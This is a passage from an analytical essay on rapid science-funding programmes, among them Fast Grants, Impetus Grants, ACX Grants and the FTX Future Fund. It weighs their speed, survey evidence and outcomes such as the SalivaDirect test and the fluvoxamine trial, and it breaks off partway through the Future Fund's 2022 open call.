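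The committees did this without a new law on ethics review. Some set up small groups that met whenever an application arrived, and most put COVID-19 applications first. Members were at home and free to meet online, even at weekends. Committees also began reviewing incomplete files and accepted signatures and minor documents later. Some of the work may therefore have been done before the official count began, in which case the 10.5 days would slightly understate the time taken.

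Nineteen of the 21 committee representatives who answered said the quality of review was as good as usual, but only 13 said it was as strict, and four said it was less strict. Most of the leniency concerned paperwork, and none of them reported weighing the burden on patients differently. Five thought other research had waited longer as a result, although the pandemic had paused much of it anyway.

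If anything, the Dutch figures support the complaint that much of the usual delay is avoidable. They don't cover US boards, so they can't refute the founders' account. British regulators made a similar change, and Chinnery and colleagues report that the time from choosing a drug to approval for the first patient fell from months or longer to days. Legal and medical technology departments still delayed Dutch researchers, which fits the founders' remark that boards were not the only offices slowing research.

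But a trial that is approved quickly may still not finish. In Britain, several mid-sized drug trials competed for the same patients, often without knowing that others were testing similar drugs. When infections fell after the first wave, none of them was close to completion. The government responded by setting up a national panel to choose which drugs to test. Some of the trials that Fast Grants paid for may have faced the same shortage of patients. A private fund that makes many separate small grants can't organise a country's hospitals around one large trial.

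### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Time to decision | Applicant effort | Share funded | Grant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours promised in April 2020, over a week for many winners; 14 days promised from July | 30 to 60 minutes | about 4% | $10,000 to $500,000, average about $190,000 |
| UK February calls | 20 to 34 days from deadline to final ranking | short form, no figure in hours | about 10% | average about £900,000 |
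| UK rolling call | 10-day target; no surveyed winner waited over 10 weeks | no figure | about 8% | average about £900,000 |
| UKRI Agile Call | target of 2 weeks, later 6; often over 10 weeks | simplified form, no figure in hours | about 13% | average about £300,000 |
| RADx Tech | 35 days on average | 53 hours on average | about 8.5% | no figure |
| NSF RAPID | no figure | 2 to 5 pages | no figure | up to $200,000 |

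The RADx Tech time is the only measured average, and it covers just the projects that reached the final stage. The times for the February calls leave out the days before Whitty's decision, and they run from the deadline, so anyone who applied early waited longer. The waits on the other British calls are as winners remembered them, and rejected applicants' waits may have been different.

The share of applications funded is a poor guide to how strict the reviewers were. People with little chance of winning are more likely to apply if the form takes half an hour than if the application takes 53 hours. Fast Grants was short of money, whereas the British rolling call had money left and rejected nine out of ten applications on their merits. The grants also paid for different things, from a few months of data collection under RAPID to national drug trials in Britain.

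## 2021 onwards: what the recipient surveys and the funded projects show

About a year after the first awards, the founders of Fast Grants asked recipients how much difference the money had made, and published the answers in their June 2021 essay for a16z. Nature covered the survey that August in *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021) and reported about 80 responses from a programme that had made some 260 grants.

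| What recipients said | Founders' figure | Nature's figure |
|---|---|---|
| The work would not have happened without the grant | 64% | 67% |
| The grant sped the work up by a few months | 32% | about a third |
| They spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% | more than 55% |
| They would change their research "a lot" if funding were unconstrained | 78% | almost 80% |
| Their research would become more ambitious | 81% | not given |
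| They would work outside their usual field | 62% | not given |
| They would pursue more ideas that others think unlikely | 44% | not given |

The founders had hoped that Fast Grants would speed up projects by a few months, and 32 per cent of respondents said it had. Twice as many said their work would never have happened without the grant, which the founders called "a dismaying surprise". Recipients rated the established science funders' response to the pandemic 5 out of 10 on average. When asked how much the pandemic had changed their view of how quickly science can move, they gave an average of 9.

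Nature's 67 per cent and the founders' 64 per cent probably come from the same answers. The founders' first two figures, 64 and 32 per cent, add up to 96 per cent, so a few people must have answered in some other way. If Nature left those people out, 64 out of 96 gives 67 per cent. For example, if 81 people replied, 52 saying the work would not have happened and 26 saying it came sooner, those groups would be 64 and 32 per cent of the total, and 67 and 33 per cent once the other three people were removed. Neither Nature nor the founders explained the gap.

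The remaining questions were mostly about the ordinary funding system. A scientist who spends a quarter of her time on applications won't get much of that time back from one quick grant of $190,000, because she still has to raise the rest of her laboratory's budget. The founders wrote that their question about unconstrained funding was about freedom to spend existing money, while Nature described the funding in that question as permanent as well as unconstrained. Scientists might well become more ambitious if they no longer had to worry about their next grant, even if the rules on spending stayed the same. These answers support trust-based grants, and perhaps long ones, but they don't help much in judging quick decisions.

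### How far to trust the answers

About 30 per cent of recipients replied. If they were a random sample, the share of all recipients who would say their work depended on the grant would probably be within 9 percentage points of the 64 per cent found among those who replied. But scientists whose projects had gone well, or who hoped for more money, had more reason to reply than those whose projects had failed. The share among all recipients could be anywhere from about 20 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, to about 89 per cent, if they would all have agreed.

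Even a full set of replies would have come from people judging a funder that had just paid them and guessing what they would have done in 2020 without the money. The founders did not survey the more than 5,000 applicants they rejected, some of whom could have described what happened to similar projects that Fast Grants didn't fund. UKRI, the British funder, also relied partly on recipients' opinions, but it paid an outside consultancy to collect them, and Kolarz and colleagues added interviews and an analysis of publications.

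A few recipients gave reasons to think their work depended on Fast Grants. John Bell, the Ottawa cancer researcher, told Borthwick that his vaccine work would have been impossible without it. Canada's public health research agency later gave him a major grant, based on the early data that Fast Grants had paid for. The agency also later funded Jonathan Maguire's study of COVID-19 in families. Fast Grants may have made these later awards possible by paying for the first results, or the agency may have liked both projects enough to fund them anyway, some months later.

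In their essay, the founders wrote that it was "quite possible" that most recipients would have raised the money eventually. Their best guess was that Fast Grants had brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. They also wrote that it had not changed the timeline for vaccines, which they considered the most important part of the response to the pandemic. The effect they claimed is much smaller, and more plausible, than the one readers might infer from the 64 per cent figure.

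About 356 papers credited Fast Grants in a little over a year, or roughly 1.4 per grant. Some were highly cited, including studies in Nature and Cell of how patients' immune systems respond to the virus and how its variants spread. But scientists usually thank every funder who contributed to a paper, so the count includes work that would have appeared without Fast Grants.

Early signs of success were not very reliable either. In 2020 The Audacious Project pointed to an experimental vaccine at Stanford, a new antibody at Oxford and a Johns Hopkins trial, begun within two months of the grant, of a type of blood pressure drug. The founders named none of these in their list of noteworthy projects a year later.

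### The saliva test and the search for variants

Early in the pandemic, most COVID-19 tests required a trained person to push a swab deep into the patient's nose, and both swabs and staff were scarce. A Yale team called SalivaDirect developed a test that used saliva instead. The founders of Fast Grants reported that the team could not get timely money from its own School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion. They said the team's work showed that saliva could give results as good as a swab.

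The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the test for emergency use in August 2020, according to Stiffman's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). That was at most about four months after the team received its grant. The ordinary NIH process would have taken several months longer.

SalivaDirect is probably the best example of a Fast Grant that made a practical difference. The problem was urgent, the team was ready, and a regulator with no stake in Fast Grants judged the result good enough to use. But the ordinary NIH timetable may be the wrong comparison, because NIH also had a fast programme for COVID-19 tests. That programme, RADx Tech, began in the same month as Fast Grants and took about 35 days to decide, so Fast Grants may have saved the Yale team a month or two. The founders did not estimate how many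 people took the test because of their grant. Most of the test's value presumably came during the swab shortage, which ended long ago.

Fast Grants also paid laboratories to sequence the virus, or read its genetic code, in patient samples to see which variants were spreading. The founders were surprised by how little sequencing the United States was doing when more dangerous variants took hold in late 2020. They wrote that their grants "helped enable roughly a sixfold increase" in US surveillance sequencing around the beginning of 2021.

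This claim is hard to assess because the founders gave no starting figure and did not say how much of the increase came from laboratories they had funded. They also wrote that they had paid for sequencing before other funders did, so Fast Grants may have brought the increase forward by some weeks or months. Health officials trying to spot a new variant would value even a few weeks, but that is a smaller achievement than a lasting sixfold rise.

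### The drug trial

In the same essay, the founders reported that an early analysis of one trial suggested a common generic drug, which they did not name, might reduce hospital admissions by about 40 per cent. Two months later, Cowen announced a similar result for fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, from a trial that Fast Grants had helped fund, so fluvoxamine was almost certainly the unnamed drug.

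Cowen had been following fluvoxamine since at least December 2020, when he listed several promising results in *One marginal Covid-19 and Fast Grants update* (Marginal Revolution, 2020). In a small trial at Washington University in St. Louis, none of the 80 patients who took fluvoxamine became seriously worse, compared with 6 of the 72 who took a placebo. Eric Lenze, who led the trial, named Fast Grants among his funders in a talk (Lenze, 2021), but did not say which of his studies it had supported.

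The larger trial, TOGETHER, was co-led by Edward Mills of McMaster University. It was a platform trial, which tests several drugs under one set of rules and lets researchers add or drop drugs as they go. It ran in Brazil, so it avoided the American ethics boards that the founders blamed for delaying other trials. Mills told The Hospitalist that the whole trial cost less than $8 million for nine treatments and 4,000 patients, with the money coming from Fast Grants and the Rainwater Charitable Foundation. Cowen called the grant "a major investment" made at very short notice, in Marginal Revolution's *New fluvoxamine results from McMaster University (and Fast Grants)* (2021). Mills told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial, and that the quick money had helped the team start recruiting in Brazil.

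The team began giving patients fluvoxamine on 20 January 2021 and had its final data 219 days later. *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) reported that 79 of the 741 patients on fluvoxamine (11 per cent) needed hospital-type care, compared with 119 of the 756 on placebo (16 per cent), a relative reduction of 32 per cent with a plausible range of 12 to 48 per cent.

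Much of the later argument was about what counted as hospital-type care. The researchers counted patients who were transferred to a hospital and those whom doctors observed for more than six hours in a COVID-19 emergency centre. The difference was much clearer for the emergency centres, where 7 patients on fluvoxamine and 36 on placebo stayed that long. Hospitals admitted 75 patients on fluvoxamine and 97 on placebo for COVID-19, and 17 and 25 patients died. Both of these differences could easily be due to chance. Reis and colleagues defended their measure by saying that Brazilian hospitals were full and the emergency centres were doing hospital work, including keeping patients for several days and ventilating them.

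Some of the publicity used a comparison more favourable to the drug. In Marginal Revolution's *The new fluvoxamine results have been published* (2021), Cowen quoted a newspaper report that among patients who took most of their pills, fluvoxamine cut hospital admissions by 66 per cent and deaths by 91 per cent. But this comparison leaves out 16 of the 17 patients who died in the fluvoxamine group. Some of them may have stopped taking the pills because they were becoming very ill, in which case leaving them out makes the drug look more effective than it was.

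Borthwick reported in January 2022 that doctors in many countries were already prescribing fluvoxamine for COVID-19 and that Ontario had added it to its guidelines. But in December 2021 an American NIH panel had found too little evidence to recommend for or against the drug, according to Offord's *A Closer Look at the New Fluvoxamine Trial Data*. The panel objected to the outcome measure and to the comparison of patients who took their pills.

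The FDA declined to authorise fluvoxamine for COVID-19 in May 2022. *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment* (Leo and Erman, 2022) reported that the agency had doubts about counting emergency stays of more than six hours. David Boulware of the University of Minnesota, who had applied for the authorisation, replied that the agency had used a different standard for new drugs from large companies. He also argued that poorer countries often had no other treatment. His first objection has some force if the agency did treat similar evidence differently, but even a consistent regulator might have wanted a second large trial.

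Later trials did not repeat the result. Lenze's team ran a larger version of its first trial, but an independent board stopped the larger trial early because it had little chance of showing a benefit. *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment* reports that 13 of 272 patients in that trial got worse on fluvoxamine, compared with 15 of 275 on placebo. Offord's *What's the Evidence for Fluvoxamine in COVID-19?* reports that COVID-OUT, a trial of three cheap drugs published in August 2022, found that none of them prevented hospital admission or death. A US trial using the same daily dose as TOGETHER found no improvement in recovery, admissions or deaths, according to *Repurposed Medicines for Viruses With Epidemic or Pandemic Potential*, a 2026 review.

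Researchers who pooled the trials reached different conclusions. *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* (2023) found no clear benefit. It estimated that the drug lowered the odds of going to hospital by 24 per cent, with a plausible range from a 44 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* (2024) found the drug better than a placebo, especially at the higher dose that TOGETHER used, but called for more large trials.

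Fluvoxamine therefore probably has at most a modest effect on the early course of COVID-19, and may have none. However, only 6 per cent of the TOGETHER patients had been vaccinated. Vaccination makes hospital admissions rarer, so the later trials may have had less chance of detecting a benefit.

The grant may still have been a good one. TOGETHER tested a cheap, plausible drug in about seven months, and the same platform tested ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine and several other drugs that people were already taking without good evidence. Such tests are useful even when the drug doesn't work. Mills's team also continued to study fluvoxamine. In 2026 McMaster University's *Common antidepressant fluvoxamine eases long COVID fatigue* reported that it had helped patients whose tiredness persisted long after infection. That is a different use of the drug, and other teams will need to repeat the result.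 Supporters of rapid grants should no longer cite the 2021 finding as evidence that Fast Grants delivered a proven treatment.

### A vaccine for the next coronavirus

The founders listed a possible vaccine against many coronaviruses at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) among their speculative grants, probably the mosaic-8 candidate from Pamela Bjorkman's laboratory. Mosaic-8 combines fragments of eight related viruses to try to train the immune system to recognise features they share. In July 2022 her group published results from several animal species, and Caltech reported that the vaccine had produced immune responses even to viruses not included in it.

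Human trials took longer. According to Caltech's *Multipurpose vaccine shows new promise in the presence of pre-existing immunity*, the first was scheduled for 2025, and the Gates Foundation, NIH and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations were among the funders of the later research. If the vaccine works, Fast Grants will have been an early contributor among many.

The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) reports that a trial of a comparable vaccine from the University of Washington began enrolling about 368 healthy adults in Australia in January 2026, with results expected by 2028. David Veesler, who led the animal studies, is on the public list of Fast Grants recipients, and his university received some of the money Fast Grants gave for this kind of vaccine in late 2021. It isn't clear whether any of that money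 funded this vaccine.

Even if one of these vaccines succeeds, the speed of the original funding decision may have mattered little. A laboratory that gets its money nine months sooner may finish nine months sooner, but the path from a first grant to a result in people has taken about eight years. Early money could still have mattered by sustaining work on an unfashionable idea until larger funders took an interest. That would be a reason to praise Fast Grants for taking risks, which a slower funder could also do.

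### Critics and replies

Supporters have sometimes claimed more for Fast Grants than its founders did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, an NIH reform proposal, said that Fast Grants and a later fund for research on ageing had "delivered breakthroughs". SalivaDirect might count as a breakthrough. The fluvoxamine result looked like one in 2021 but no longer does, and the vaccines are still unproven.

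Shahar Avin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, told Nature that the demand for Fast Grants and the survey results pointed to much untapped potential in research. But he wanted to know whether the projects Fast Grants funded were as good and as influential as those that ordinary funders chose. Nature reported that some studies suggest fast projects can have more impact than conventional ones, but the paper it cited is from 2018 and predates Fast Grants, so it can't show how good the Fast Grants projects were.

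According to the advocacy website InfluenceWatch, an October 2020 Washington Post article reported that several researchers, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies. TOGETHER partly answers that doubt, because it was a large randomised trial with independent oversight. But much of its quality control came from outside Fast Grants. Ethics boards in Brazil and Canada approved the trial, a separate committee monitored the data, and a journal's reviewers checked the results. Fast Grants could review proposals quickly partly because others would review the work more slowly before any patient relied on the findings.

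In Nature, Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, defended the caution of public funders. She said they tolerate less failure and review proposals more rigorously because they spend taxpayers' money. Fast Grants' founders accepted that many of their grants seemed to have led nowhere, and argued that this could be a sign of healthy risk-taking. They also wanted NIH's approach to be one of several funding methods, which is compatible with Ginther's point. But her argument explains NIH's caution better than it explains government funding in general, because the US National Science Foundation has let its own staff award rapid grants with public money for decades.

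Brian Nosek's criticism is harder to answer. He runs the Center for Open Science, which tries to make research easier to check and repeat, and he told Stiffman that efforts to improve science are usually made with good ideas and good intentions "but without good evidence" that they work. Nosek has ties to the programme and its founders. His centre received a Fast Grant, and he sits on the board of an advocacy group whose biggest donors are the Collison brothers. He praised the new donors for experimenting and asked them to evaluate the results. The founders wrote in 2021 that they planned to examine the funded projects more closely, but they do not seem to have published a full evaluation since.

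David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, was more worried about who holds the money. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that very large grants to individuals can be "deeply problematic", and that some scientists he had spoken to thought the donors treated science like the taxi business, as an industry ripe for disruption. Others complained that donors knew little about how different fields work. He was talking about a wider group of technology philanthropists, some of whom have given far more to new institutes than anyone gave to Fast Grants.

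Fast Grants is less open to this criticism than most. Its donors had no formal part in choosing projects, and the $50 million they gave over nearly two years was about a thousandth of what NIH spends in one year. They did choose the subject, but few people in 2020 would have objected to money for COVID-19. Being small relative to total funding would be a weaker defence in a small field where a few donors supply most of the money.

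### The study that would settle it

Researchers could learn a lot by comparing the projects that Fast Grants narrowly funded with those it narrowly rejected, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Reviewers' scores are never exact, so projects just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good. If the funded projects then do much better, the grant is the most likely reason.

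The 64 per cent figure from the founders' survey can be tested. If it is accurate for projects near the funding cutoff, we would expect about two thirds of the narrowly rejected projects not to have gone ahead. If most of them did, the recipients overestimated how much they needed the grant. Researchers could find out by asking the rejected applicants and checking their answers against preprints and trial registries. A sample of 50 rejected projects would easily be enough to tell whether about 36 per cent had gone ahead, as the survey implies, or 75 per cent.

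The Fast Grants software recorded reviewers' scores, so much of that data may still exist. The funding cutoff would take some work to find, because the champion rule let a project with one very high score beat another with a better average, and Cowen made the final decision. Researchers would first have to compare the scores of funded and rejected projects, then look for a point at which the chance of an award rose sharply.

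Because money was short in April 2020, some similar projects may have received it in mid-April, weeks later or not at all, depending on when donors gave. Comparing these projects would help to show how much a few weeks' delay harmed the research, which a simple comparison of funded and rejected applicants can't do.

Neither comparison would answer Avin's question about quality. To answer it, an ordinary panel would have to score a sample of the same applications at its usual pace, without knowing which had won grants. Specialists who didn't know who had funded the work could then judge the completed projects to see which panel had predicted their quality better. They could only judge projects that someone had funded.

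No study appears to have compared applicants who narrowly won a Fast Grant with those who narrowly missed one. Researchers have made similar comparisons for ordinary grants, but the results can easily mislead. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'*, from the Research on Research Institute, describes a comparison of applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant and later applied for another. Those who had missed the first time had the higher citation impact. Rejected applicants were probably more likely to apply again if their work was going well, which would have left weaker ones out of the comparison, so the result doesn't show that rejection improves scientists. A study of Fast Grants would need to trace all the rejected applicants near the line, including those who stopped working on COVID-19.

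A second difficulty is that projects near the funding line may not be the ones that matter most. Havari compared how the output of winning and losing applicants for European Research Council grants changed over time, and found long-term benefits in several fields. The comparison near the line had not shown these benefits, which seemed to come from the top-ranked applicants. The founders of Fast Grants hoped for a few very valuable successes. If every reviewer had rated a project like SalivaDirect highly, a study of borderline projects would leave it out and could find little effect.

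A new rapid fund could avoid some of these problems by planning its evaluation before it opens. It could keep every score, ask all applicants for permission to contact them a year later, and choose by lottery among the projects its reviewers find hardest to rank. The lottery would take minutes, and the fund could later compare winners and losers who differed only by luck.

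## 2021 to 2026: rapid grants in science after the emergency

In the autumn of 2021, while Fast Grants was paying out the last of its donations, the biologist Martin Borch Jensen tried the same method in ageing research, a field with no emergency. He was chief scientific officer of Gordian, a biotechnology company he had co-founded. He told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, that he got the idea from hearing Patrick Collison describe what Fast Grants had achieved. The results of Fast Grants seemed to him very similar to those of NIH's year-long cycle, so he saw no reason to keep the paperwork and delay.

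In Lifespan.io's *Martin Borch Jensen*, he recalled an application that took him about a month to write. It had about 12 pages of science, but justifications, descriptions of animal procedures and other material brought it to a hundred pages.

### Impetus Grants

Borch Jensen called his programme Impetus Grants. The application was less than a page long, and more than 600 arrived by the deadline of 1 November 2021. Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1* reports that the programme funded 98 projects and decided on most of them in under three weeks. Trainees from a mentoring scheme Borch Jensen had just started built the reviewers' software in a few weeks, and one of them, Lada Nuzhna, later took over as director. Several of the main donors had made their money in cryptocurrency.

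Impetus Grants' terms were close to those of Fast Grants. *About Impetus* lists grants of $10,000 to $500,000, a 10 per cent cap on university overhead, short progress forms and a request to post papers publicly before journals accept them. Impetus Grants puts its total spending at $34 million. Subtracting its two later rounds leaves about $20 million for the first, or roughly $200,000 a grant, almost the same as the Fast Grants average.

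At least three reviewers read each proposal, including two with more than ten years' experience in ageing research and one who knew the particular topic. Impetus asked them "could this work" rather than "could this fail", and tended to fund a project if one reviewer strongly supported it, as under the champion rule. Borch Jensen told FAS that reviewers judged the likely impact of an idea without knowing who had proposed it. This prevents one of the shortcuts that critics of rapid grants worry about, in which hurried reviewers favour famous applicants.

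Reviewers could still reject a project for its design, however permissive the question sounds. Impetus Grants' *Guide for writing Impetus applications [2023]* (2023) told applicants that reviewers would ask whether a successful experiment would clearly prove or disprove the hypothesis. One of its examples of a bad plan used a measure of kidney function to track ageing in ordinary mice, even though that measure doesn't decline with age in them. A clever outsider might never notice this flaw, which a specialist can spot in a minute. Borch Jensen said that finding the right reviewers was the hardest part of the programme. He wanted critical people who knew the field but were open to new ideas and had no stake in their friends' topics.

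Impetus also had to judge a wider range of applicants than Fast Grants, which was meant for principal investigators. Students, postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but not yet their own laboratory) and people outside universities could apply. Impetus would fund ideas that had no early results, if the applicant had somewhere to do the work.

| | Round 1 (2021) | Round 3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
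| Applications | over 600 | 1,050 |
| Grants | 98 | 34 |
| Share funded, all applicants | 15% | about 3% |
| Professors | not given | 3.4% |
| Postdocs | 16% | 3.3% |
| Students | 26% | 2.3% |
| Others | 9.6% | 2.9% |

Students did best in the first round, and Impetus took pride in this. It overstated the case when it added that students, postdocs and outsiders are not eligible for NIH grants, because Borch Jensen himself had won an NIH award meant to help a postdoc start a laboratory. Students and postdocs together received a little under a quarter of the Impetus grants, so most of the money went to more senior people.

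By the third round the students' advantage had gone. These percentages show how much harder it had become to win a grant, but they can't show that the reviewers had become more conservative, because with only 34 grants, one or two different decisions would change the figures a good deal. Impetus Grants' *Round 3* (2023) says the programme turned down many scientifically sound projects. Laboratories new to ageing research submitted 368 of the 1,050 proposals and won 12 of the 34 grants, about 35 per cent of each, so newcomers did as well as everyone else.

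Impetus estimated that about 27 per cent of its first-round projects would not have received money from traditional sources. The figure in the Fast Grants survey was 64 per cent, but that came from recipients, whereas Impetus was judging its own choices. Although a funder has an incentive to overestimate this share, Impetus still thought that an ordinary funder would have paid for nearly three quarters of its projects. Its grants saved those projects some months of waiting and a good deal of form-filling.

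The results of the grants are still unclear. The first-round announcement listed four clinical trials, ten possible treatments and 19 studies that would challenge current assumptions, but these were plans. Impetus also arranged a special issue of the journal GeroScience in which scientists could publish negative results, so that nobody would avoid a risky idea for fear of having nothing to publish. Borch Jensen thought his method would very likely support more breakthroughs and more failures than the same money spent in the traditional way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

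According to a more recent text that appears to come from Impetus Grants, copied onto an unrelated website, over 200 papers acknowledge Impetus's support, and a trial of the drug rapamycin for slowing the ageing of the ovaries has had encouraging early results. Neither claim should carry much weight until the trial's full results are published. If the early results hold up, a grant decided in three weeks will have taken about five years to produce a result in people, much as with the coronavirus vaccines.

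### A blogger with volunteer experts

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had less expertise. In late 2021 he offered ACX Grants for almost any good project, scientific or not, and received 656 applications. He had $1.5 million, partly his own and partly from readers, and people told him to answer applicants within a month or two.

*So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes frankly what it was like to judge proposals in fields he didn't know. One applicant wanted $60,000 to run computer simulations of possible antibiotics. Alexander could look up how many people die of resistant infections, but he couldn't tell whether the chance of finding a drug was 10 per cent or a tiny fraction of 1 per cent, whether better laboratories had already tried, or whether $60,000 was a reasonable price for the simulations.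 He also had to compare the proposal with a professor's study of gender norms.

So he asked for help. Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the charities that do the most good, lent him specialists in some subjects. For biology he put together a committee of five from friends, acquaintances and a reader who left good comments on his blog. The members' ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, but his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

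If 0.55 is the average correlation between any two members' scores, a standard formula for combining ratings suggests that the committee's average score would correlate at about 0.86 with that of another committee of five similar people. Several quick opinions can therefore produce a fairly stable ranking even when each one is noisy. The ranking could still be wrong, because biologists may share mistaken beliefs about what will work.

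A champion rule loses some of that stability because it depends on the highest score rather than the average. Three ACX proposals received the best possible rating from one evaluator and the worst from another. Some of these splits were scientific disagreements. In others, Alexander wrote, one evaluator saw the useful things a project would let people do with viruses, while another saw that it could also enable bioterrorism. The founders of Fast Grants had reasoned that a bad grant costs at most the money spent on it. That is true of a project that leads nowhere, but if an evaluator gives a low score for fear that the work could hurt people, one enthusiast shouldn't be able to override it.

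The biologists also missed things unrelated to biology. The committee had approved of one applicant's science, but a friend who invested in start-ups asked why the applicant's earlier backer had stopped paying and pointed out that an impressive executive was missing from the company's recent reports.

Confused, Alexander took reassurance from signals he had meant to ignore, such as a Harvard degree or an earlier gift from Collison. He then realised that other funders might start to rely on him in the same way. His admission alone doesn't prove that the Fast Grants reviewers relied on such signals, but it makes the critics' suspicion more believable.

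Even paying people was hard. PayPal charged 2 to 3 per cent, and banks limited the size of transfers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, agreed to make the payments, but charity law barred it from funding political work and barred Alexander from giving directly to his own programme. The Mercatus Center had spared Fast Grants most of these problems.

Alexander ended the essay hoping to invent a new kind of institution so that he would never have to run a grants round again, but he has since run two more. For the latest, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The 39 he described ranged from $5,000 to $150,000 and totaled about $1.6 million. Volunteers who knew each subject reviewed the shortlisted proposals, and the charitable platform Manifund handled the money. Two of the evaluators also won grants. Alexander disclosed this publicly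 and brought in an outside funder to help pay for both grants. Fast Grants disclosed less about its own co-founder's award.

### How the ACX projects turned out

Alexander has also followed up on his grants more openly than most funders. In 2025 he published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* on Astral Codex Ten, going project by project through the first two rounds, which together cost about $3 million. The evidence is mostly self-reported, and many recipients didn't reply. At least two returned the money, including one recipient who found the research harder than he expected.

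He was most impressed by the groups that lobbied governments or worked on animal welfare, though he suspected that lobbyists might just be better at sounding successful. He felt "most ambivalent" about the science grants. Many scientists could point to published papers, but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed because of them. For example, a study of what the public thinks of deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials was published in a good journal, but he still didn't know whether it would make such trials more likely.

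Applicants with strong credentials usually did better than the small, scrappy teams he had hoped to discover. This disappointed him, and it counts against the idea that a rapid fund should back unknown people. But the comparison covers only applicants he funded, and the unknown ones may have had less money and help from elsewhere.

Alexander tried to estimate the total value of the grants. The start-ups were worth perhaps $50 million, and an early investor might have owned 5 per cent of them, or $2.5 million. Start-ups made up about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable four fifths did equally well, they were worth around $10 million. He treated this as a rough check, since much of the value came from one company and it is a guess that the charities did as well as the start-ups. A reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested that he ask the rejected applicants whether they had made progress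 anyway, a comparison that Fast Grants never made either.

### Who pays for the next stage

Nadia Asparouhova, a writer on technology and philanthropy, studied rapid funds through interviews in 2023. The main limit she identified was that work started with a small grant needs a larger funder later. A few hundred thousand dollars can produce a first result, but it isn't enough to keep a laboratory running for years.

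Borch Jensen had planned for this. Impetus's funding was equivalent to only 4 to 7 per cent of what NIH's ageing institute spent on the basic biology of ageing, so he aimed to fund bold ideas until NIH would support them. But Impetus sometimes paid for the next stage itself. In its second round, in June 2022, it made 14 grants totalling $4 million, and Impetus Grants' *Round 2 Results and collaboration with Hevolution* shows that some of the money went to further measurements in two rapamycin trials from the first round.

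The clearest ACX example is oxfendazole, a possible new treatment for parasitic worms. Most evaluators thought it was the most promising proposal of the first round, and Alexander cancelled his five or six weakest grants to give it more money. By 2025 donations had helped to pay for toxicity and other laboratory studies, and NIH was funding three trials in patients in Peru. NIH might well have funded those trials anyway, but the lack of a modest sum for unglamorous safety studies can hold up a cheap drug.

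Rapid funds are also less permanent than the agencies they hope will take over. Fast Grants closed after giving away its money. Impetus finished its third round in September 2023, and its website still describes that round as closed. Norn Group, which runs Impetus, remains active and was advertising grants to bring researchers to America in September 2026, but the posts it lists for the past year don't announce a fourth Impetus round. The copied text mentions a fourth round, for which Impetus was still seeking at least $5 million. Kindora's *Norn Group*, a summary of tax filings, shows one grant of $243,000 in the latest filing and 21 grants worth about $6.8 million in the previous one.

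Alexander expected to open his next round in late 2026 or early 2027. Smaller offers include the quick awards for early ideas in the Foresight Institute's *Longevity Biotechnology Grant*. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network and donated to Impetus, set up a separate fund, Balvi, for work on COVID-19.

These gaps matter when comparing speeds, because the three weeks that Impetus advertises start when an applicant submits the form, which she can only do while a round is open. Someone who had an idea in October 2023 and waited for the next general round would still have been waiting three years later. Despite its delays, NIH has a deadline every four months.

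### Long grants at the Arc Institute

Three of the people behind Fast Grants, Collison, Patrick Hsu and Silvana Konermann, later helped to launch the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Unlike Fast Grants, it supports its scientists for renewable eight-year terms.

This fits the Fast Grants survey, in which most recipients said that they spent much of their time on applications and that freer funding would change their research. A scientist with eight years of secure funding writes far fewer applications and can drop a failing project without asking a funder's permission or wondering how that will look at the next renewal.

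ACX Grants had allowed some of that freedom on a small scale. Alexander paid one team to write software for checking the design of drug trials. The team later received money from the FTX Future Fund, a much larger rapid fund, and then dropped the project for AI safety research when GPT-4 came out. A funder that held people to their original plan would have stopped them or made them apply again.

But an institute can offer this only to the few people it hires, and hiring the wrong person ties up money for years. It also doesn't help a scientist elsewhere who needs $50,000 next month, who would still need a rapid fund that happened to be open.

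## 2022 to early 2024: the first fast funds for AI safety

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, about twice what Fast Grants raised in total. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its interests included AI safety, pandemics and economic growth.

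The Future Fund rejected Peter Elam's application, but he praised its quick, simple process and wrote that Fast Grants had inspired it. Both programmes capped university overhead at 10 per cent, though the Future Fund copied that rule from Open Philanthropy.

### The open call

Applicants had three weeks, until 21 March. The fund told them it aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. According to website text that its head, Nick Beckstead, later quoted, the fund would probably need only a week to approve a request for under $1 million if it understood the idea, liked it and saw no major risk.

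The Future Fund received more than 1,700 applications. In a June update, it reported funding 69 of them, or 4 per cent, for about $26 million (Future Fund, 2022). The average grant was roughly $380,000, twice the Fast Grants average. Fifteen of the grants, worth $5 million, were for work on AI.

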